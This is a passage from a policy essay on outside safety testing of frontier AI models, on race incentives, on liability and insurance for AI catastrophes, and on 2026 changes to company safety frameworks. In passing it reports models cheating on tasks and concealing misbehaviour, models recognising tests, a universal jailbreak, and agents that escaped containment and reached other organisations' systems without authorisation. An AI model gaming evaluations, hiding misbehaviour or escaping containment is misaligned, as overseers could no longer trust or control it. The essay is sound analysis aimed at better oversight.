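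| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Longest of any outside tester | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Longest of any outside tester | More than 5 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | About a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These periods are much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but the comparison exaggerates the drop because the six months included OpenAI's own work to make the model safer, while the later figures cover only outsiders' access. The figures also depend on what a company counts as release. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google listed for its outside testers was a preview dated 6 May, six weeks after the public could first use the model. Long access also proves little by itself, since xAI reported the longest period without naming the testers.

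METR (2026) spent ten days with Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. It did not try to assess the model's intentions. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic also let it read the model's reasoning. Ten days with that much information may well be more useful than a month of sending questions to a closed system, though METR has to trust what the company tells it.

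Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days where they used to get weeks. It adds that several testers often have to share one connection to the model, and that they reach its request limit before they can finish a large test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside tester, Frontier Design, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. Besides the testers' names, readers need to know how long each tester had.

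Companies can reasonably argue that testing each model for six months no longer makes sense. METR published evaluations of four Anthropic models between 9 June and 9 November 2026, and much of what testers learn about one model carries over to the next. However, capability can change considerably even when the version number changes little. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

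Those observations of an early snapshot of the model date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released it. Testing early gives the company time to act on the findings, but the model may change afterwards. If testers wait for the version that customers will get, the company will have announced a release date or be about to, which is when a bad result is most inconvenient.

### Why testers cannot insist on more time

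Outside testers mostly depend on companies to give them access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited connections. A tester who thinks ten days is too short can refuse the job, which leaves the public with no outside test, or accept and do what is possible in that time.

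Payment is only one way an evaluator can depend on the companies whose models it tests. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research. A company could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing that access.

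Harder tests can also cost more than a small organisation can afford. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and buyers compete with bidders that include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the benchmark would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

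It is harder to tell how depending on AI developers affects evaluators' candour. METR drafts its summaries of Anthropic's models, Anthropic can review and edit them, and METR signs off on the final text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR (2026) says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

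The post reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI approved the post despite these unflattering findings, but we can infer little from this about whether testers would criticise the company itself or say publicly that a release should not go ahead.

Competition also limits what outside evaluators can publish. METR got deep access for a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other AI developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and say how much they relied on redacted material, but readers have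 to rely on METR's account of what that material showed.

METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, so neither company could edit the reports. But testers can only do this once a model is public, which is too late to influence its release.

Testers sometimes cause delays themselves. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and it resumed most of its testing around 1 October. A company that had agreed to wait for every outside test would have been delayed too, which is one practical argument against giving any single tester a veto.

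### Two firms that would both gain by waiting

Economists have a standard explanation for why companies might rush to release a product even when none of them wants to. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each built a similar AI technology, which may be dangerous. Each firm can release it now, or test it for one period and release it in the next if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market later, because it has gathered users and their data and because people dislike switching. If the product is dangerous, it causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

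Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period. Two firms that enter the market together split this equally, but a firm that enters first keeps 80% of the market when the other arrives. The technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the two products are so alike that either both are dangerous or neither is. A catastrophe costs the sellers $1.2 billion in total. Tests always find the danger.

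If both developers release now, each earns $500 million in each of two periods when the technology is safe, and pays $600 million when it is not. The technology is safe half the time, so each earns $200 million on average. If both test first, each misses a period of sales but never pays for a catastrophe, so each earns $250 million on average.

A firm that releases alone does better still, averaging $300 million. It earns $1 billion and then $800 million when the technology is safe, and pays the whole $1.2 billion when it is dangerous. The firm that waits gets 20% of the market half the time, which averages $100 million. The table shows a firm's average profit for each combination.

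| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases now** | $200 million | $300 million |
| **Firm tests first** | $100 million | $250 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and make $200 million each, although each would have made $250 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses far more than the firms. If a catastrophe did $20 billion of harm, releasing now would cause $10 billion of expected harm that one period of testing would have prevented. In return, the public would have a 50% chance of getting a safe product one period earlier.

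The size of the first mover's advantage affects whether firms race to release. If the first firm keeps only 65% of the market, releasing alone is worth $225 million, less than the $250 million from testing together. Neither firm wants to start a race, but if one expects the other to release, it will release too, because waiting would then bring only $175 million. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to "fear of missing out". If the first firm keeps only 55%, each firm does better by testing, regardless of what the other does.

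At 65%, two firms that trusted each other could agree to wait, and both would want to keep the agreement, but at 80% each would gain by breaking it, so someone would have to enforce it. Nobody knows the right figure for AI. Users' habits and data may keep them with one company, but the paper also cites work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright suggesting that the advantage from data is weaker in some markets.

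Firms are more likely to race when their products are similar. If one firm's technology could be safe while the other's was dangerous, a firm that waited would sometimes get the whole market because its rival had failed. In the 80% example, the race is forced, but trust could prevent it if the two risks were independent. AI developers use similar methods and data, so their risks are probably far from independent.

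### Waiting for a rival to find the danger

The model can also produce the opposite result, in which firms hold back and let a rival take the risk. This happens when tests are unreliable, the first mover's advantage is small and the products are alike. The first release then gives the other firm a free and very accurate test.

Suppose the product has a 60% chance of being dangerous, a catastrophe costs $1 billion, tests catch only 70% of dangerous products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. Both firms would make $100 million on average if they released together, but a firm that waits while its rival releases makes $180 million, because it enters only after seeing that the product is safe. If both wait and rely on their poor tests, each makes $47 million, while a firm that releases alone makes only $20 million. Both firms therefore wait, since each makes more by waiting whatever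 its rival does.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but entry is too low only by the standard of the firms' joint profits. They find that society does best if neither firm releases in the first period when a catastrophe would be bad enough and the second period matters about as much as the first. The firms' reluctance to release then benefits everyone else.

AI companies might hold back in this way over a particular feature, such as letting an agent spend a customer's money. For whole models, the shrinking test periods suggest that rushing is more common, though this is weak evidence because automation would also have shortened the tests.

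### Small risks and the limits of the model

The model applies less to rare catastrophes than its subject suggests. A race in this sense occurs only if releasing in the first period loses money on average, since otherwise the firms would release immediately even if they could coordinate. An early release easily loses money when the chance of danger is 50%. With a 1% chance and the same $1.2 billion bill, the expected cost is $12 million against $990 million of expected profit, so even a company with no rivals would release immediately. Waiting would make financial sense at that level of risk only if the bill exceeded $99 billion, or 99 times a period's profit.

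For small risks of very large harm, the main problem is that the company pays for so little of the harm, and competition is secondary. Competition matters more if a company's leaders care about deaths beyond what those deaths would cost the company. Such leaders might want to delay a launch even when launching sooner would be more profitable, and a rival's launch date puts pressure on them that a monopolist would not face.

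The model also takes test quality as given. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real firms decide how much to spend on safety, but leave modelling this choice to future work. A company that feels rushed can cut the number of tests as well as the time for them.

### When nobody can undo the release

In the model, firms can withdraw a dangerous product after one period, which prevents further harm. Early release therefore has value beyond sales, because the firm learns whether the product is safe and can act on what it learns. Choi and colleagues note that this information is worth nothing to a firm that cannot withdraw the technology.

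In the 80% example, if a dangerous product does the same harm again in the second period and the firms pay for it again, each firm would lose $100 million on average by releasing together, and a firm releasing alone would lose $300 million. Both firms would therefore test first instead of racing. But this requires that the firms can pay the second time. If the first catastrophe takes everything they own, their profits are the same as in the original table, so they still race and the public suffers twice the harm.

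In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans examined how quickly society should adopt AI. He concluded that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms and whether they can reverse adoption. If they learn mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them little, and early adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for early adoption is stronger when they can reverse it after finding a problem. If they can learn by testing and cannot reverse adoption, testing first is much better.

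Some problems with AI products can be fixed after release, but others cause harm that cannot be undone. Early release may well be the quickest way to find and fix a chatbot's ordinary faults. But if someone has already made a virus with a model's help, switching off the model will not remove the virus, and if people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot switch off their copies.

Choi and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, public support for models with downloadable weights, because cheap alternatives would reduce the advantage of going first. That might slow the race, but it would also lead to more models that cannot be withdrawn, whereas Choi and colleagues assume that firms can always withdraw a model.

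Firms in the economists' model learn of any danger within one period, but a first year without incident is little evidence of whether a real AI system could help with a biological attack.

### What more time would buy

More time would improve elicitation. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used a minimal set of tests meant to give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not establish an upper limit, and said that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It judged from trends and other evidence that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may be right, but it is an inference and does not rest on seeing the model fail at such projects.

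Extra days also let testers repeat a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. If a cap on requests limits the testers to 300 runs, they have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. With 3,000 runs, the chance is 95%.

When a test takes place can matter more than how long it lasts. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting round the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly check the final version, and points out that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI. A second short test after the fix would have taken little effort and shown whether the fix worked, which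 mattered most to anyone relying on the safeguards.

Other problems may remain even with more testing time. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. With more time, it could have closed the loopholes and run the tasks again, though a model that cheats this readily may find new ones.

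Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI has seen this in its own pre-release tests, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Running the same test ten times as often would then measure its behaviour in tests more precisely but reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

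Nobody has established how large this effect is. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that the model took a situation to be a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because readers need such an estimate to judge how far to discount the good results.

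More testing time just before launch would also not prevent harm that a model causes during training or internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that launch is no longer the important barrier, which suggests that companies should bring outsiders in much earlier.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It does not think the usual pre-release testing can settle whether it had, however long the testing lasts, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

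## Companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause

A developer deciding how long to test a model weighs the sales it would lose to delay against what a catastrophe would cost it. That cost has an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Someone who owns too little to pay for the harm they might cause is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company has only its $100 million to lose. It may therefore build a station it should not build and spend too little on making it safe.

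### What a $1.5 trillion company leaves out

In Shavell's model, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes chooses the level of care x that minimises c(x) + p(x) × H. Here c is the cost of care, p is the probability of an accident and H is the harm. If its assets A might not cover the harm, it minimises this instead:

c(x) + p(x) × min(H, A)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose an AI company worth $1.5 trillion could cause a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm. Without testing, the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and every $100 million of yearly testing halves it. (All these figures are invented.)

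| Yearly testing | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm averted by the last $100 million | Company's own expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 2,000 | $2,500 million | $750 million |
| $200 million | 1 in 4,000 | $1,250 million | $375 million |
| $300 million | 1 in 8,000 | $625 million | $188 million |
| $400 million | 1 in 16,000 | $313 million | $94 million |
| $500 million | 1 in 32,000 | $156 million | $47 million |
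| $600 million | 1 in 64,000 | $78 million | $23 million |

For society, testing is worth its cost up to $500 million a year. The company stops at $300 million because the next $100 million would save it only $94 million. Skipping the remaining 40% of worthwhile testing saves the company $200 million a year, but it makes a catastrophe four times as likely and adds $469 million a year to the expected harm.

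A company worth less than $200 billion would not test at all, since even the first $100 million spent on testing would save it less than $100 million. Shavell proves more generally that a company with assets below some level takes no care. Real developers don't always follow this rule. Anthropic was already testing its models for biological dangers in 2023, when investors valued it at a few billion dollars, so something other than liability must have motivated it.

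Shareholders stand to lose the $1.5 trillion, but victims would probably recover much less. Most of a young technology company's market value comes from profits that investors expect it to make, and a court can't seize those once the business has collapsed.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, and Shavell shows that this reduces the problem. Suppose the courts require $500 million of testing. Under strict liability, a company worth $1.7 trillion would spend $400 million and accept a 1-in-16,000 chance of losing everything. That would cost it $506 million on average, so under the negligence rule it is better off complying. The $1.5 trillion company would still break the rule, because its cheapest option costs $488 million, slightly less than complying. The rule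 also depends on courts knowing that $500 million is the right amount, and nobody has the data to work that out for AI.

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause also has little reason to buy insurance against it. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm buys full cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. The share would be the same for a company worth $1.5 trillion that might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe.

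### What happened when Texas made drillers post a bond

The best real-world evidence of this comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what oil and gas producers did after the state made it harder for them to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

When a well stops producing, the producer is supposed to plug it with cement to keep oil and salty water from leaking into the groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a producer about to close has a financial incentive to skip it, and the state ends up with what the industry calls an orphan well. An earlier version of the study, Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that nearly all the orphan wells belonged to small firms that together accounted for a fifth of production. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed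 for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

During the 1990s, a Texas oil and gas producer with a clean record could pay the state $100 a year instead of setting money aside. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Producers could deposit their own money, but 97% of those with bonds bought a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer failed without cleaning up. One option was a $25,000 bond covering up to ten wells. At the usual rates, it cost a safe producer between $250 and $625 a year, while one that the insurer considered risky might pay $2,500 or more and have to put up collateral.

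Producers had to have a bond when they next renewed their yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, which had nothing to do with how careful it was. So for most of a year, Boomhower could compare producers that had a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

Many small producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, 14.9% of all producers left that year, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of producers, but only from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. Producers outside the largest fifth cut output by about 5% on average once they needed a bond.

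The damage also fell. Departing producers had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards they left about 3. The number of orphan wells per parcel of land they had operated fell by 65%. Violations of the water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market altogether.

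The evidence is strongest for departures and production, because the staggered renewal dates were almost random. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower had to compare the periods before and after the law, so something else may have contributed. He looked at the other rules Texas changed at the time and found they were mostly procedural.

The bonds were also small. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging one well at between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells would seldom cover them all. The bonds apparently still changed behaviour because they gave insurers a reason to find out which producers were dangerous and charge them more. They did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned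 well count continues to grow*.

One reason may be that large producers can sell their old wells to small ones. In the four states the NBER summary covers, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than others to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales make sense, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But a sale also lets a rich company pass its clean-up bill to one that may never pay it. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell proposes letting courts collect from the parent company.

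### Large companies, lost races and rescues

Frontier AI developers are much richer than small Texas drillers, and Trout finds little evidence that the major ones are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks they are. They disagree partly because they consider disasters of different sizes. Trout counts an accident as catastrophic if it does more than $100 million of harm, an amount a large AI company could pay. Friedman has in mind events such as Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic. Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which the richest technology companies could pay, but the pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

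Shavell's model also leaves out the owners' wish to keep their company in business. Trout draws on work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. How the wish to avoid this loss affects safety depends on what the owners think is most likely to bankrupt the company. If it is a lawsuit, they may take more care than is efficient. If it is weak sales, they will cut spending on care to stay in business, even below the level that Shavell's model predicts.

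Suppose each $100 million of testing also delays the $1.5 trillion company's models slightly, adding a 1-in-10,000 chance that a rival drives it out of business. That costs the company another $150 million on average. Each step in the table now has to save it at least $250 million to be worthwhile, so the company stops after spending $200 million on testing instead of $300 million, which doubles the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 4,000.

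Trout cites studies in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though a shortage of money could explain this without any fear of closing. That fear should be strongest at AI developers that depend on investors' continued faith, and weaker at Google or Meta, which have other profitable businesses. Elon Musk has said that he held back from AI until he decided it was coming regardless. Friedman quotes him as saying that, given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, "I'd rather be a participant".

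The expectation of a government rescue also weakens a company's incentive to test. Economists call this charity hazard, and it helped make large banks careless before 2008. If the shareholders of the $1.5 trillion company expected a rescue to preserve half its value, they would have only $750 billion at risk and would again stop at $200 million of testing.

A government might have good reasons to rescue a developer responsible for a catastrophe. Friedman suggests that the developer could be the one best placed to prevent the next catastrophe, and that if it went out of business, a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor might acquire its staff and technology. A government would find these arguments hard to resist in an emergency, and developers know this in advance.

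### How an insurer could pay for the tests

If the law made the company in the example insure the full $5 trillion, the insurer would have to charge at least the expected loss, which is $625 million a year with $300 million of testing and $156 million with $500 million of testing. An insurer that could verify the tests could therefore offer a discount of $469 million for $200 million of extra testing, and the company would accept. Because the premium is due every year, the company would start paying for its level of testing while the managers who chose it were still in their jobs.

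An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that won't run a particular test. It can pay for research that no single developer would fund, too. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. An insurer covering several AI developers could fund work on elicitation methods or human uplift trials, because it would benefit from fewer claims whichever developer used the results.

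Insurers normally price a risk from past claims, but AI catastrophes have produced none. Insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure of the odds, so a developer that thinks the odds are tiny will find the price too high. Many claims could also arrive at once, because a fault in one widely used model can hurt thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers could not cover a $5 trillion policy, which would be about seven times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The broker Aon put that capital at $715 billion at the end of 2024.

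Shavell also points out that compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. If it can't, the premium does not depend on care, and a fully covered company has no financial reason to take any. In his example, an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy, and may then skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for when its own money was at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about cases where the insurer cannot observe the customer's care.

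An insurer can easily check that an AI developer gave its model a virology test. It will find it much harder to judge how hard the testers tried to draw out what the model can do, and making less effort costs less and produces a more reassuring score. The insurer would need its own testers, with the kind of access that outside evaluators now struggle to get.

Insurance can also discourage a company from testing for dangers. Trout, who favours compulsory cover, acknowledges that some insurers have encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A written report that a model could help make a weapon helps the engineers who have to fix the model, but after a disaster the victims' lawyers could use it against the company. An insurer worried mainly about losing in court may therefore prefer that nobody writes the report.

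### What insurers would cover in 2026

In January 2026, new standard wording took effect that allows American insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, produced the wording, and insurers can choose whether to use it. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. An executive at Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

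Businesses that use AI can buy some insurance. Munich Re has for years sold cover against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a company called Armilla that pay out when a tool such as a chatbot makes costly mistakes. These policies mostly cover product failures, which buyers already punish. AI developers have much less cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of its sources thought the true figure was much lower, and all agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims the company might face. For comparison, Anthropic had agreed a month earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

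A pandemic would exhaust a $300 million policy almost immediately, so the insurer has little reason to study that risk. Trout expects the same problem under a broad insurance requirement, because insurers would cover routine claims and exclude catastrophes. He wants the law to require cover specifically for catastrophes that hurt third parties, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because its shareholders would still bear the loss.

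### The nuclear industry's arrangement

American nuclear power stations have operated under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Before the act, insurers would cover only $60 million per station, and companies were unwilling to build stations that might bankrupt them. The act required operators to buy the available insurance, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped the industry's liability at the total.

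Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Since January 2024, a large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, operators must contribute up to about $166 million for each of the country's roughly 95 large reactors, whoever caused the accident. Liability is capped at the combined total of around $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

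Price-Anderson shows that a government can get private insurers to cover a frightening new technology before there is a useful record of accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American industry's worst, led to about $71 million in insurance payments, and no accident has triggered the shared contributions. But the $16 billion cap is small compared with the cost of a worst-case accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The law makes a nuclear operator judgment-proof above the cap. Trout also criticises the government for charging operators essentially flat rates for its share of the cover, which gave careful operators no discount.

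Sharing the cost of accidents did give operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates each station, and an insurer they jointly own considers those ratings when it sets premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Price-Anderson wasn't the only reason for this oversight, because operators also feared that one more accident would turn the public against the whole industry. They also had a federal regulator that kept inspectors at every station and could shut a reactor down, and no AI developer has a comparable regulator.

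### Making rivals pay the rest of the bill

Friedman proposes a similar system for AI, called shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remainder. He takes the idea from the state funds that American insurers pay into, which cover customers' claims when an insurer goes bankrupt.

Suppose there are five developers worth $1.5 trillion each, and one causes $5 trillion of harm. It loses everything, and each of the other four pays $875 billion. The developer at fault has no more at stake than before, so it would still spend only $300 million on testing. But its rivals now have a reason to object. If it spent $500 million instead, their combined expected bill would fall by $328 million a year, so they would gain even if they paid the extra $200 million themselves.

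Developers would also have a reason to share safety tools. A developer that invented a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models would benefit when competitors copied it, because the developer would have to help pay for any catastrophes those competitors caused. Friedman expects developers to agree on common testing standards, commission audits and set up a joint insurer. He suggests an exemption from competition law in case a court treats this cooperation as collusion.

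He addresses moral hazard by making the responsible company spend all its own money first. He also points out that victims already bear the losses a company cannot pay for. Moving those losses to rivals who understand the technology is an improvement as long as the rivals can reduce the risk.

It is doubtful that they can. Developers guard the details of their models closely, and Anthropic is unlikely to show rivals the evidence it kept METR from publishing. A developer also has a reason to call a rival's model dangerous whether or not it is. And it would be hard to collect $875 billion from a developer in China under an American law.

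Friedman's method of dividing the bill also needs improvement. Each developer would pay according to its risk, which he suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a company that doubled its catastrophe testing would owe the same amount unless the formula also included the quality of its tests, which somebody would have to judge.

Friedman concedes that his system depends on courts finding developers liable. If victims can't prove which model helped to create a virus, nobody pays and there is no remainder to share.

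### Would fear for their own lives be enough?

A natural objection is that AI developers don't need the threat of a lawsuit to make them careful, because a model that killed everybody would kill them and their families too.

A developer's share of the loss is much smaller than its share of the gain. A founder who owns 5% of a company that captures a tenth of a new model's economic benefits receives one two-hundredth of those benefits but, if everyone dies, suffers only one of the eight billion deaths. Suppose that launching early would make this founder $100 million richer, and that he values his life at $10 billion, hundreds of times the figure American regulators use for an ordinary citizen. On self-interest alone, he should launch early as long as the chance of extinction is below 1%, even though a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

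Competition weakens the incentive further. If a founder believes a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, holding back hardly improves his own chance of survival.

Having a lot to lose doesn't make people look for bad news. Before 2008, the heads of American banks had large stakes in them but did not insist on severe stress tests. A founder who is confident that his model is harmless will see little need to spend $500 million confirming it.

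The objection is much stronger when the founder thinks the risk is high. A founder who believed their next model had a 10% chance of killing them, and that a test could halve that chance, would pay almost anything for the test. This may partly explain why the companies whose leaders warn of extinction also do the most catastrophe testing. That motive would not apply to a disaster that kills a million people, or does $5 trillion of damage, but leaves the founder alive and the company bankrupt. Being judgment-proof matters most in disasters of that size.

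Supporters of liability and insurance can't easily answer the objection in the case of extinction, because these remedies make a company pay after the event, when there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a much larger one, he would let courts add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. A developer would then have a financial reason to test for the worst outcomes, provided that a smaller accident is likely to come first.

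## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 after warnings from their own systems

Weil's proposal depends on a smaller accident coming before the catastrophe, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had several. AI agents that the companies were testing or training escaped the environments meant to contain them, and some gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they gave the companies the feedback that catastrophe testers usually lack. If organisations act only after feedback, both companies should have done little about the danger before the incidents and much more afterwards. That is largely what happened, though both had acted on some test results before anything went wrong.

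### How the promises to pause changed

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in the October 2024 version.

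Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, where a pause would be hardest to keep and perhaps most needed.

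Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest protections. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

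Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It deserves some credit for admitting this. Still, a promise to pause is easy to keep when no rival is close, so the promise was needed mainly when competition was strong.

OpenAI had already loosened its own rules in April 2025. Under its first framework, from December 2023, it would stop developing any model it still rated critical after safeguards. The revised *Preparedness Framework* instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while the company develops such a model, and lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject their safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards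 stronger than the rival's.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers, which helps explain why it reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake. A researcher at another organisation thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

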